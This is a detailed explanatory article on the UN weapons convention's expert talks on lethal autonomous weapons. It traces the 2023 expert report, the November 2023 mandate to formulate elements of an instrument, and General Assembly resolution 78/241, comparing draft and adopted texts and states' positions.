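# The 2023 UN expert report on autonomous weapons and the mandate to draft elements of an instrument

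## The weapons convention and its expert group before 2023

In May 2023 a United Nations expert group on lethal autonomous weapons adopted a short report, and in November the states it reports to told it to formulate the elements of an "instrument", a word that covers both treaties and political declarations. In December the UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on these weapons. Governments still dispute what these decisions mean, because none of them settled whether the instrument should be legally binding. In *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, Blanchard describes the whole debate as stuck on that question.

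### Autonomous weapons and the law of armed conflict

An autonomous weapon is one that selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention once a person has activated it. UN documents usually call these weapons "lethal autonomous weapons systems" (LAWS), and states have not agreed on a definition. The definition above matches the one in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC).

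A warship's close-in defence gun is one example. Once a sailor switches it on, it fires when its sensors detect an object whose speed, heading and radar signature match the stored profile of an incoming missile. The sailor can watch and call off the attack, but no person chooses the particular missile or the moment of firing. A landmine works on the same principle with much simpler parts, so the ICRC counts mines as autonomous weapons too. Its definition does not require artificial intelligence. A drone that only steers itself, or that locks on to a target a person has already picked, falls outside the definition.

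Armed forces have mostly kept tight limits on how they use autonomous weapons. They typically use them against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians, and with a supervising operator who can intervene. The ICRC is concerned that these limits are loosening.

Three rules of international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, carry most of the argument. Bruun, Bo and Goussac (2023), in *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), set them out as follows:

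- **Distinction.** The parties to a conflict must tell civilians from combatants, civilian objects from military ones, and active fighters from those who are wounded or want to surrender. They may attack only military objectives.
- **Proportionality.** They may not launch an attack if they can expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
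- **Precautions in attack.** They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means and methods that minimise civilian harm, and cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

The difficulty with autonomous weapons is largely that a commander has to judge an attack before activating the weapon, while a soldier with a rifle can judge a target at the moment of firing. After activation, a fighter may surrender or a bus may drive into view. In the ICRC's view, the commander must be satisfied beforehand that every strike the weapon might make, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, would be lawful.

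Bruun and colleagues found wide agreement that people may rely on autonomous functions to some extent and that humans remain accountable. They also found that experts disagree about IHL's requirement that an attacker aim at a "specific military objective". Some hold that this can mean a class of targets, such as all tanks of one type, while others hold that with an autonomous weapon it must mean one particular target. If the narrower reading is right, existing law would already rule out many uses of these weapons; otherwise, states that want such limits would have to write them into new law.

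### How the convention works

States have held most of their talks on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that took effect in 1983. It is meant to ban or restrict weapons that cause unjustifiable suffering to combatants or strike civilians indiscriminately. The main treaty contains only general provisions, such as how to join and how to add protocols. The bans and restrictions are in five protocols, which cover undetectable fragments, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war. Any party may propose another protocol. According to *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, an overview by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), 126 states had joined the convention by July 2023, but only 109 had accepted the laser protocol and 97 the protocol on explosive remnants.

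The parties, formally called the High Contracting Parties, meet every year and hold a larger Review Conference roughly every five years. They decide by consensus, meaning that a text passes if no party formally objects. Any party can therefore block a protocol, even though it would be free not to join it. Expert groups under the convention also decide by consensus. Non-party states, international organisations and campaign groups may attend as observers, who can speak and circulate papers but have no part in the decision. These observers include the ICRC and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations.

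The consensus rule has not always prevented agreement. In 1995 the parties banned blinding laser weapons before any army had used them on the battlefield. States had last banned a weapon before its use in battle in 1868, when they prohibited certain exploding bullets. Doswald-Beck (1996), in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, described how the effort nearly failed. Sweden and Switzerland first raised the matter in 1986, when most governments considered such weapons science fiction. At the last preparatory meeting, in January 1995, 25 countries supported a protocol and only the United States opposed one. Human Rights Watch then published details of American laser programmes, members of Congress wrote to the Defense Department, and the department reversed its policy on 1 September, three weeks before the Review Conference opened.

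The new American policy also shaped the wording of the *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995), which prohibits states from using or transferring lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. Ten states wanted to ban production as well, but four objected that this would require verification, and the idea was dropped. The ICRC now cites the protocol as a precedent for autonomous weapons. The comparison is limited, because a blinding laser has one objectionable purpose, while autonomy is a way of operating that navies already rely on for missile defence.

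### From expert meetings to the report of 2022

The CCW parties took up autonomous weapons in 2013 and held informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, as Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records. At their 2016 Review Conference they created the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which is open to every CCW party and first met in November 2017. Its original mandate was to explore the issue and agree on possible recommendations. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin explain in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems* that the parties deliberately left the mandate broad because, after three years of talks, they still held very different views of the problem and its remedy.

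The group's main product in its early years was a list of 11 guiding principles, which the CCW parties endorsed in November 2019. The states affirmed that IHL applies fully to autonomous weapons, that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them because accountability cannot pass to a machine, and that a state developing or acquiring a new weapon must determine whether its use would be unlawful. They also agreed to consider the risks of hacking and of terrorists acquiring the weapons, and not to hamper peaceful uses of the technology. In the last principle, they affirmed that the CCW "offers an appropriate framework" for the issue.

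Ten of the principles dated from 2018. The one added in 2019 concerned "human–machine interaction", which should ensure that states use these weapons lawfully. The group did not specify how much human involvement that requires. Most states preferred the term "human control", but the United States favoured "human judgement" and insisted on removing "human control" as a stand-alone phrase from the 2019 report. The campaign group Article 36 (2019) pointed out that the 2019 version had added a single paragraph, and criticised France and Germany for presenting the list as a political declaration.

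In 2021, with a Review Conference due in December, the GGE met for 20 days, more than in any earlier year, under the Belgian ambassador Marc Pecsteen de Buytswerve. He proposed a political declaration to record the progress so far and a new mandate to work towards an "instrument" on the regulation of these weapons. Bruun's *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems* reports that India, Turkey and the United States thought the draft declaration went too far, while Austria, Brazil, Chile, Ireland and Mexico thought that merely repeating the guiding principles would not go far enough. Some delegations, including the American one, worried that the word "instrument" might imply a treaty. Russia rejected the chair's plan and wanted to renew the existing mandate. The November 2023 mandate used the word "instrument" again, with the phrase "without prejudging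 its nature".

In the end the group agreed on a few paragraphs and made no recommendation about its own future. Pecsteen issued the substance as a chair's summary, under his sole responsibility. In SIPRI's survey of the following year, also titled *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, Boulanin attributes much of the failure to Russia and a handful of others, particularly India and Cuba, which opposed most elements of the draft. Sixteen states, including Brazil, Germany and South Africa, responded with a joint statement that countries should use a veto "responsibly and seldom, and only when all other avenues are exhausted". The Review Conference then gave the group ten days of meetings in 2022 and a modest mandate to consider proposals.

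Ambassador Flávio Soares Damico of Brazil became chair in February 2022, less than two weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine. States spent the first two days of the March session arguing over whether and how it could proceed. The Russian delegation wanted a postponement, partly because, it said, sanctions had kept some of its experts from flying directly from Moscow to Geneva. Damico turned the rest of the week into an informal meeting so that states could at least discuss one another's written proposals. In July he presented a draft covering possible limits, the human control or judgement that IHL requires, and the responsibility of states. Boulanin describes the discussion as intense but generally constructive. Russia, Cuba and, to some extent, India criticised most of the text and spent much of their speaking time on formalities.

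Little of the draft survived. In the United Nations' *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022), the members agreed on elementary points of law: a state is responsible for its internationally wrongful acts, and both states and the people who plan and conduct attacks must comply with international humanitarian law. The group listed five options, from binding instruments to no further legal measures, without choosing among them, and recommended that it "intensify" its consideration of proposals.

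Chile, Mexico and the Stop Killer Robots campaign concluded that the CCW had reached a dead end, while France, India and the United States still thought it was the right forum. In October 2022 Austria delivered a joint statement in the First Committee, the General Assembly's disarmament committee, on behalf of 70 states, including the United States. The signatories said they did not immediately intend to start a separate process. But the First Committee decides by vote, so no single government can veto a decision there.

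### The camps at the start of 2023

By this time states held roughly four positions, with a good deal of overlap.

A large group of states wanted a binding treaty. Chile and Mexico had proposed elements for one, Argentina, the Philippines and nine other states had drafted a sixth CCW protocol, and the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of mostly developing countries, also called for binding rules. They started from the premise that existing IHL is insufficient. Austria, Brazil and the ICRC had argued in 2021 that compliance with IHL requires value judgements that people cannot hand over to machines, and many supporters of a treaty also had ethical objections to letting an algorithm pick human targets. In *Autonomous weapons*, a statement for the March 2022 session, the ICRC questioned whether political commitments could be precise enough to prevent weapons that other states consider illegal, or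 could give governments confidence that others would honour them. Some critics replied that there was too little evidence of humanitarian harm to justify new law. In response, the ICRC pointed to landmines, which also strike without their user choosing the victim and whose toll on civilians is well known.

France, Germany and six other European states proposed a two-tier approach that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. China also proposed a two-tier approach in a separate paper. Much of the idea's appeal is that it concerns the content of rules, so states can accept it without first agreeing on the rules' legal force. The ICRC wants both tiers in a treaty, Bruun counts China among the supporters of a binding instrument, and the United States acknowledged in 2022 that the approach was compatible with its own non-binding proposal.

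States differed on what to prohibit. Those who wanted to build on existing IHL would ban weapons that nobody can use in compliance with it. Using such weapons is already unlawful, so the ban would clarify the law more than extend it, although a clear list could help governments decide what not to build. The ICRC, Argentina and Palestine wanted to go further and prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. In 2021, France, the Netherlands and Switzerland had disputed that the ICRC's proposed limits on targets were legally feasible.

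The United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea preferred a non-binding text of principles and good practices. They held that IHL already covers these weapons but that states lack a shared understanding of how to apply it. The American delegation had also argued that greater accuracy could make some attacks more ethical, and that premature regulation might forfeit this benefit. When discussing a treaty, its head repeated that "form should follow function", meaning that states should agree on the limits they need before choosing the kind of document. Supporters of a treaty answered that one function of the CCW is to codify the law of war.

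Russia opposed new rules of any kind. According to the monitoring group Reaching Critical Will, the Russian delegation in July 2022 denied that autonomous weapons were so unusual as to need "restrictive regimes" and rejected the idea that IHL required modernising. Its view that existing law was adequate was close to the British and American position, and it had said in 2021 that it could support a non-binding manual or compendium. The larger difference was that the United States and its partners were offering text on the responsible use of these weapons, while Russia objected to most of what the chair drafted.

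A government's position on a treaty did not always predict how it acted in the group's meetings. Cuba had publicly supported a binding instrument, but it had also joined Russia in criticising most of Damico's draft. Damico stayed on as chair for 2023, and because the group decided by consensus, he needed a text that neither country would block.

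## The expert report of May 2023

The CCW parties had given the group ten days of meetings in 2023, from 6 to 10 March and from 15 to 19 May. Its mandate was to "intensify the consideration of proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". The parties added that the group could take the convention's existing protocols as an example, which allowed for a treaty but did not require one. Support for a treaty was growing outside the group. The ICRC noted that 32 Latin American and Caribbean states had met in Costa Rica in February and called for urgent negotiations on binding rules.

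### The rival proposals

States submitted six working papers. *Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems* (2023) came from Australia, Canada, Japan, the Republic of Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, and Poland later became the seventh sponsor. It looks like a treaty, but its last article provides that the text creates no legal obligation. Under the draft articles, states must not design autonomous weapons to target civilians, to conduct attacks that would invariably cause excessive civilian harm, or to conduct attacks for which commanders and operators would not be responsible. States may develop such weapons only if users can anticipate and control the effects of an attack as far as distinction and proportionality require. To achieve this, they should test the weapons rigorously, review their legality and consider limits on targets, duration and area.

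The sponsors also listed what a commander should weigh before an attack, including whether civilians are likely to be present, how many lawful targets the weapon might find, and how well it identifies them. The commander must intend to strike "specific or potential targets" that are military objectives, or to deny the enemy a particular location. The word "potential" fits the broader reading of IHL, under which an attacker may aim at a class of targets. In another article, the sponsors suggested that commanders may sometimes need to consider using an autonomous weapon as a precaution, because it might harm fewer civilians than the alternatives.

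Fourteen states wanted a binding Protocol VI to the CCW. They built on *Draft Protocol VI* (2022), which Argentina and ten other states had proposed, and Colombia, Palestine and Peru joined as sponsors in 2023. According to the Philippine News Agency, the 2022 draft required states to regulate the autonomous weapons it did not ban so "that meaningful human control is retained" throughout their life cycle. The two camps therefore disagreed about human control as well as legal force. The United States and its partners asked whether a commander could control the effects of an attack, while the protocol's sponsors made human control over the weapon a requirement in itself.

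Austria's paper was more specific about what a user must do. The people authorising an attack would have to limit the weapon's running time, area and number of engagements enough to make an informed judgement about the outcome. They would also have to be able to adjust or stop the weapon if conditions changed enough to invalidate that judgement.

Pakistan proposed an international legal instrument. The State of Palestine (2023) proposed a "normative and operational framework", the CCW's neutral phrase for whatever rules might emerge. *Taking on the War-Builders* (Acheson 2023) reports that the Palestinian delegation pointed out in March that nearly every state wanted autonomous weapons to be predictable, explainable and traceable. The delegation argued that existing IHL contains none of these conditions because its drafters did not have to deal with autonomy. It also asked delegates what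 rules they would choose if they did not know which country they represented.

Russia submitted a paper on how its armed forces would develop and use weapons with artificial intelligence. In the March debate, its delegation argued that states need to prohibit only weapons that clearly could never comply with the main principles of IHL. It added that all highly autonomous weapons might be usable in some circumstances, since armed forces already operate many of them. A prohibition based on this view would cover very little.

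Israel argued that IHL does not require human control, because the law does not prescribe how states should comply with it. Chile and Mexico replied that if existing law were always enough, there would be no reason to have the CCW. France wanted to ban "fully" autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that operate entirely outside human control and a chain of command. Acheson, who writes for Reaching Critical Will, objected that hardly any weapon could meet that description, because people always take part in building and deploying weapons.

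### Damico's draft

Damico's draft report, dated 6 May, was the GGE on LAWS's *Report of the 2023 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2023). It characterized the weapons under discussion by what they can do, once activated, "without further human intervention", much as the ICRC defines them. Its central prohibition barred states from deploying or using such weapons if "their effects in attacks cannot be anticipated and controlled", as IHL requires in the circumstances. The draft also listed measures that would help users meet this standard.

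Much of the wording matches the American-backed draft articles. Both texts contain the test of whether a weapon's effects can be anticipated and controlled, almost the same list of limits on targets and operations, and measures against automation bias, which is operators' tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Damico started with language that six sceptics of a treaty already accepted and added some requirements that most delegations wanted, notably that a weapon be understandable and traceable.

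Fifty-two states supported the draft in a joint statement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Convention on Conventional Weapons runs out of road* (2023), and others called it a minimum. On the first day of the May session, Sri Lanka (2023) described it as a good basis for work but found several gaps. The words "without further human intervention" could exclude a weapon from the characterization if a person pressed a button but had no real influence on the system's decision. The prohibition covered deployment and use but not development. Damico had also listed predictability and explainability among the measures, whereas Sri Lanka wanted to ban weapons that lacked them.

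Other delegations had objected that IHL does not contain these requirements. Sri Lanka answered that states had designed the law for weapons under human control and now needed to develop it. Both sides could accept Palestine's point that the requirements were new, but they drew opposite conclusions from it.

### How the group adopted the report

The final negotiations began on the evening of Thursday 18 May. After the formal meeting ended at six o'clock, Damico invited selected states to a long informal meeting on the text. Stop Killer Robots reports that civil society groups and the ICRC were not free to comment on the report, and that Russia interrupted the European Union several times, which ultimately prevented the EU from speaking.

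The time for formal work ran out on Friday with no agreement. Campaigners and the ICRC stayed in the room as the talks continued informally, and Russia asked the chair to remove them. Many states objected, and Stop Killer Robots says that earlier CCW meetings had let observers stay in such situations, but Damico ruled that they must leave. *UN expert talks on autonomous weapons continue to go round in circles* (Moyes, 2023) reports that the exclusion also applied to observer states and international organisations.

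The remaining delegations negotiated until about one in the morning on Saturday 20 May. The report nonetheless records its adoption on Friday 19 May. That sentence, including the date, was already in Damico's draft of 6 May.

The public record seems to omit Thursday evening and Friday night, when states settled the final wording, so it is hard to establish which government removed which clause. Stop Killer Robots complained that the informal talks on Thursday evening and Friday went unrecorded, but there are recordings of Friday's morning and afternoon meetings. UN Geneva's *2022 Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on emerging technologies* (2023), a mistitled log of the morning meeting, lists a recording from 10:10 to 13:04. Apart from the chair, Russia spoke longest, for about 18 minutes, followed by the United States, for about 11. UN Web TV's *10th Meeting, 2nd Session Group of Governmental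 Experts* (2023) is a video of nearly three hours from the afternoon. Stop Killer Robots attributes the result to Russia and other states investing in these weapons, and Acheson accuses Russia and the United States of stalling "through different tactics".

### What survived from the draft

The adopted text appeared in French as the GGE on LAWS's *Rapport du Groupe d'experts gouvernementaux sur les technologies émergentes* (2023). Its conclusions and recommendation take up less than two pages. The table compares its main clauses with Damico's draft, with paragraph numbers in brackets.

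| Subject | Damico's draft | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|
| Characterization | Weapons that, once activated, can identify, select, track and apply force to targets without further human intervention (19) | None; a characterization should take account of possible future developments in the technology (20) |
| Prohibition | States must not deploy or use weapons whose effects they cannot anticipate and control, as IHL requires in the circumstances (20) | States must not use weapons that are incapable of being used in compliance with IHL (21(b)) |
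| Control | Trained operators need clear procedures for activating and deactivating functions (21(c)); those responsible must, where feasible, be able to interrupt or disable the system (23) | Compliance with international law requires control over the weapons (21(c)) |
| Targets, duration and area | Development and deployment must include measures, where appropriate, to "control, limit, or otherwise affect" these (21(a) and (b)) | When necessary, states should limit these (22) |
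| Predictability | Systems must be sufficiently predictable, reliable, understandable, explainable and traceable (21(d)) | Dropped |
| Accountability | States should ensure a responsible chain of command, train users, and have ways to report and investigate possible violations (24) | Dropped, except that states should, when necessary, train and instruct operators (22(c)) |
| Risk assessment | States should assess and reduce the risks of unintended attacks, civilian casualties and bias in operators or software (26–28) | Dropped |
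| Legal reviews | Reviewers should consider technical performance, intended use, and possible tasks and targets (25) | States should determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances, and may share good practices voluntarily (23) |
| Next mandate | The group should develop "a single set of measures" by consensus (30) | The parties should decide on further work by consensus in November (24) |

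Without a characterization of LAWS, states had not settled which weapons the report's other conclusions covered. The report refers throughout to weapons based on emerging technologies "in the area of" LAWS, a phrase that assumes it is already clear what LAWS are. A functional description close to Damico's reappeared in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the chair's working draft for an instrument.

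The new wording on limits is weaker than Damico's draft because it says that development and deployment "should", rather than "must", include measures. But it is clearer in asking states to limit the types of target and the duration of an operation, whereas his draft would have let them merely "affect" these. Both versions let the state judge when limits are needed. Stop Killer Robots said this discretion arguably weakens existing law. A non-binding report cannot release anyone from IHL, but a government could cite the phrase "when necessary" to defend a loose interpretation.

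On legal reviews, the group relied on one of its 11 guiding principles and invited states to exchange good practices, subject to national security and commercial secrecy. Acheson (2023) complains in *Time to Leave the CCW Chatbox* that this clause does not require a state to give up a weapon its review finds unlawful. The report's separate prohibition on use fills part of that gap, but the report does not similarly ban development.

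The group also recalled that parties to a conflict do not have an unlimited right to choose their weapons, and agreed that the UN Charter and relevant ethical perspectives should guide its work. Sri Lanka had criticised the draft for leaving out both ethics and the law beyond IHL. The ICRC welcomed the reference to ethics but found it barely reflected in the prohibition, which does not address weapons that target people.

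### A weapon at sea and in a town

A hypothetical example, which the group did not discuss, is a navy's flying munition that searches an area and attacks any large metal object with a radar signature like a military vehicle's or vessel's. Over open sea that the navy knows is free of civilian ships, the munition reliably finds enemy warships, and the commander can anticipate its effects well enough to judge the attack. In a town, the same munition confuses armoured vehicles with buses and delivery lorries, and the commander cannot know which of them will drive past while it is active.

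Damico's prohibition depends on whether the commander can anticipate and control the effects "in the circumstances of their use". The commander can do this at sea but not in the town, so states could keep the munition but could not deploy or use it in the town. Damico's list of measures also indicates how states might prevent such an attack, for example by confining the munition to a set area and making it deactivate itself at the boundary.

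The adopted prohibition applies to weapons that are "incapable of being used in compliance with international humanitarian law". The navy has shown that it can use the munition lawfully at sea, so the prohibition, read literally, does not cover the munition even when someone launches it over the town. The ICRC wrote that the formulation arguably misses weapons that are unlawful in some circumstances but not all. A more generous reader could take "incapable" to mean incapable in the circumstances at hand, but the group left out the words that would have made this clear.

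The attack on the town would still be illegal, because the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions apply whatever the report contains. But a commander or weapons designer could have used the draft to recognise the problem in advance, and under the adopted prohibition they now have to work it out from the general law. The adopted prohibition is also close to Russia's position in March, which was to prohibit only weapons that could never comply.

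### Whether the prohibition is a tautology

Stop Killer Robots called the prohibition "a meaningless tautology", and Moyes, writing for Article 36, called it circular. The ICRC concluded that it "adds nothing to existing legal frameworks". Every use of a weapon must comply with IHL, so a weapon that can never comply is already prohibited. The prohibition would be more informative if it specified which weapons these are, but the group did not name any. The ICRC had suggested weapons that learn new targets during use, and perhaps all weapons controlled by machine learning.

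The sentence, too, came from one of the group's earlier conclusions, which the American-backed paper lists in an annex. In 2019 the group concluded that states must not use these weapons if they cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate, or are "otherwise incapable of being used" in accordance with IHL. In 2023 it kept the last part and dropped the two examples.

Damico's draft avoids the same objection, even though it tied the prohibition to what IHL already requires, because it set a test of whether users can anticipate and control the effects of an attack. States could have used that test to compare weapons and plans even if they disagreed about how much foresight the law demands. The two versions differ less in whether they create new law than in how they explain existing law, and explaining existing law was also the stated aim of the draft articles.

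The report's merits lie mainly in its other paragraphs. Despite its criticism, the ICRC thought the group's structure of prohibitions and limitations "could form the basis for new international rules". The limits on targets, duration, area and scale reflect what armed forces generally do already, and the ICRC considers them necessary for compliance with IHL. It wanted more detail, such as restricting targets to objects that are military by nature, like tanks, and restricting use to places where no civilians are present. Negotiators could add such details later without reopening the question of which aspects of a weapon's use to limit.

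The clause on control also goes further than the prohibition. In a later submission to the UN Secretary-General, the ICRC cited the group's finding that control "is needed to uphold compliance with international law" and argued that this principle should guide the drafting of a treaty. In 2019 the group had agreed only that "human judgement", the American term, was essential. The 2023 text refers to "control" without "human" and does not specify who must exercise it, over what, or to what degree. States that disagreed on these points could all accept the sentence. It is still hard to reconcile with the Israeli position that IHL does not require human control, unless a machine could supply the control.

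The critics are right about the prohibition, but their charge does not apply to the whole report. The *Scenario Compendium* (2026) from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, still found no international agreement on prohibited uses beyond the general provisions of international law.

### No agreement on the next mandate

Damico had wanted the group to spend 2024 developing "a single set of measures", which would have meant combining the rival proposals into one text. His draft left open the number of meeting days. The group removed the whole plan and recommended only that the parties decide in November on its future work.

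Moyes suspected that Russia, China, India and the United States had accepted a little substance in the report because complete failure would have pushed other states towards a separate process. There is no direct evidence of this motive, but the incentive existed, since Article 36 and Stop Killer Robots were both urging governments to turn to the General Assembly that autumn. Acheson expected the November meeting to produce another ten days of talks and a mandate "more or less, or exactly, like this year's". The parties instead told the group to work on the elements of an instrument.

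## The November 2023 mandate and the General Assembly resolution

After the May report, supporters of a treaty turned to the UN General Assembly in New York. In July 2023 UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed in his policy brief *A New Agenda for Peace* that states conclude a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026 (Human Rights Watch, 2023). On 5 October he and ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric repeated that deadline in a joint appeal.

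The ICRC's *Joint call by the United Nations Secretary-General* calls for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can predict, such as those controlled by machine-learning algorithms. It describes the targeting of humans by machines as "a moral line that we must not cross". For all other autonomous weapons, it calls for limits on targets, place, duration and scale of force, with human supervision and a way to switch the weapon off. It argues that without a specific agreement, states can hold different views about how the general rules of IHL apply. A week later, the ICRC (2023) told the First Committee that using an autonomous weapon against a person would carry a significant risk of violating IHL in almost any realistic combat situation it could envisage.

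Guterres and Spoljaric renewed the appeal in August 2026. The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) quotes their demand that negotiations "must begin now".

### The Austrian resolution

Austria submitted a draft resolution to the First Committee on 11 October 2023. Stop Killer Robots' *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2023) lists 42 other sponsors, including Germany, Mexico, the Philippines and Sri Lanka. None of the five permanent members of the Security Council sponsored the draft.

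The final text is resolution 78/241, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023). In the preamble, the Assembly affirms that international law, including the UN Charter, IHL and human rights law, applies to autonomous weapons. It expresses concern about an arms race, a lower threshold for conflict and the spread of the weapons to armed groups. It also recognises that new technologies could help protect civilians "in certain circumstances".

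The resolution has four operative paragraphs. In the first, the Assembly stresses the urgent need to address the concerns about these weapons, "in particular through" the GGE. In the second, it asks the Secretary-General to collect the views of member and observer states and submit a substantive report to its next session. The third invites views from international organisations, the ICRC, civil society, scientists and industry, and the fourth puts the subject on the next session's provisional agenda.

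The resolution does not open negotiations or mention a treaty or an instrument. Turkey's delegate thanked the sponsors for amendments that emphasised the role of the CCW, so the reference to the GGE was probably at least partly a concession to states that wanted to keep the talks in Geneva. Stop Killer Robots welcomed the resolution but regretted that it "does not go far enough to call for negotiations".

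### The vote of 1 November

The First Committee approved the draft by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against. China, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates abstained.

Delegates first voted separately on eleven paragraphs, and the verbatim record, the UN General Assembly's *First Committee 28th meeting* (2023), lists each country's votes. Nobody voted against the paragraph that names the GGE or the request for a report on states' views. Belarus, Mali and Russia voted against inviting views from civil society and industry and against the new agenda item. Only India voted against the paragraph on international law. It had earlier endorsed the GGE's guiding principle that IHL applies fully to these weapons, so it probably objected to the wording, which includes human rights law and omits "lethal".

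The delegates who explained their votes disagreed less about the forum than the result suggests. Russia called the GGE "the only and best forum" and accused the sponsors of trying to undermine it. It argued that the group includes all the key states developing these weapons and balances humanitarian concerns against legitimate defence interests. India said that parallel processes would duplicate effort, and China said that new discussions in the Assembly would harm the existing ones. The United States also opposed "a parallel process" but voted in favour because the Secretary-General's report might help the GGE. Australia, Japan, Poland and South Korea took much the same position. South Africa supported the resolution as a whole but abstained on the request for the report, partly because of its cost and partly out of respect for the work in Geneva. The 164 votes in favour therefore cannot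 be read as support for moving the talks to New York or for a treaty.

Russia repeated that IHL needs no updating, and it opposed both a treaty and a moratorium. It added that autonomous weapons could outperform human operators and make errors less likely. Israel and Turkey also considered existing law sufficient, although Turkey thought that weapons outside meaningful human control would conflict with it.

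The United States objected that the time was not right to negotiate a binding instrument and that states first had to clarify how IHL applies, preferably on the basis of the draft articles it had sponsored. Australia agreed. China supported a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons "when the conditions are right", by which it meant after states had agreed on what the weapons are. South Korea warned against an "arbitrary deadline", apparently referring to the 2026 target.

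Several governments objected to the scope of the text. China, India and Israel wanted it to refer consistently to "lethal" autonomous weapons. Israel said that dropping the word would broaden the debate and slow it down. Russia complained that the text focused too much on human rights and ethics, and denied that the principles of humanity and the demands of public conscience could by themselves justify restrictions. Iran also thought human rights were out of place and criticised the lack of a clear definition.

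Egypt took the opposite view. Its delegate said that even if an algorithm could determine what is legal, "it can never determine what is ethical". Egypt wanted to prohibit fully autonomous weapons and regulate other military uses of artificial intelligence. It blamed the GGE's minimal progress on states that believed they could keep absolute dominance in the technology. Egypt has signed the CCW but is not a party to it, so it does not take part in the group's decisions.

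Other supporters saw the Assembly's work as a complement to the talks in Geneva. Pakistan wanted the GGE to develop a new protocol while other UN bodies dealt with the wider military use of artificial intelligence. Brazil hoped that "fresher views" from a larger audience would help the group that Damico had chaired. Brazil also advised governments to wait for the CCW meeting two weeks later before defining the group's next task.

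### The dispute over observers

The CCW parties met in Geneva from 15 to 17 November under the Argentine ambassador Federico Villegas. They spent the first day arguing about who could speak. Russia objected when the chair asked the parties to confirm the rules of procedure, and insisted that observers, including UN agencies and the ICRC, should speak only in informal sessions. *CCW Operates in the Dark for Lowest Common Denominator Outcomes* (Varella and Acheson, 2023) lists 22 countries that defended the established practice, including France, Mexico and the United States. Villegas offered several compromises, but Russia accepted none.

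The United Nations' *Final report* (2023) records that the parties lacked the consensus to confirm the rules. They debated informally instead, which Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meeting of high contracting parties concludes with lowest common denominator outcomes* calls unprecedented. Observers could follow the general discussion but had to leave on the last day when the parties turned to the draft report, which contained the GGE's new mandate. Varella and Acheson write that some of the talks ran so late that the building's energy-saving system reportedly switched off the lights.

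Because of the exclusion, outsiders cannot tell which government proposed or resisted which phrase of the mandate, much as with the May report. Russia raised the same objection at the annual meeting a year later, and the parties again met informally, according to *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024).

### The wording of the mandate

The new mandate is in paragraph 20 of the final report, and paragraph 18 reproduces the one from 2022. Much of the text is the same, and the table shows the main differences.

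| | Mandate of November 2022 | Mandate of November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | "intensify the consideration of proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" | "further consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", and "other possible measures" |
| Legal form | Existing CCW protocols serve as an example, alongside other options | The same, with the words "without prejudging its nature" |
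| Report | To the next annual meeting of the parties | To the Seventh Review Conference, with yearly updates from the chair |
| Timing | Ten days of meetings in 2023 | Ten days every year; work complete "as soon as possible, preferably before the end of 2025" |
| Chair | Damico, of Brazil | A representative of the Eastern European Group |

The November 2023 mandate called for "a set of elements of an instrument." Elements are the components of a future agreement, such as a characterization of the weapons, a prohibition or a rule on human control, and need not amount to a finished draft. Under the 2022 mandate, the group could fulfill its task by agreeing on a few measures, as it did in May. The new mandate required it to produce one text that states could turn into an agreement. It also went further than the "single set of measures" that Damico had proposed in May, by connecting the set to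 an instrument.

The phrase "without prejudging its nature" addresses a concern some delegations had raised in 2021, that the word "instrument" might imply a treaty. It also protects states that want a treaty, since nobody can cite the mandate to rule one out. States could therefore discuss the content of rules before deciding on their legal force, as the United States had long recommended. But content and legal force are hard to separate when drafting. A government may accept "must" in a declaration but insist on "should" in a treaty, so it may hesitate to approve wording before it knows the legal effect.

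The phrase "and other possible measures" carries over most of the old task. A state that wanted only an exchange of good practices could still propose one. But because the phrase begins with "and", on a plain reading the group could not fulfil its mandate through such measures alone.

The requirement to work "by consensus" applies both to formulating the elements and to adopting the group's report, so one state could block a single element or the whole set. The mandate does not use the word "negotiate", and Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) points out that the parties did not commit to negotiating or adopting a protocol.

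The mandate's only fixed deadline is the report to the Seventh Review Conference. The parties said that the group "should" finish its work as soon as possible, preferably by the end of 2025. The text does not mention 2026, but the usual interval after the December 2021 conference pointed to the next one being held that year. Human Rights Watch counted up to 20 days of talks across 2024 and 2025, but the mandate provides for ten days "every year", so the group could also meet in 2026. The parties scheduled the first two sessions for March and August 2024.

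The mandate did not match the timetable of Guterres and Spoljaric, who wanted states to conclude a treaty by 2026. Even if the group succeeded, it would give the Review Conference only a set of elements in 2026, and governments would still have to negotiate the treaty.

### Progress or the appearance of it

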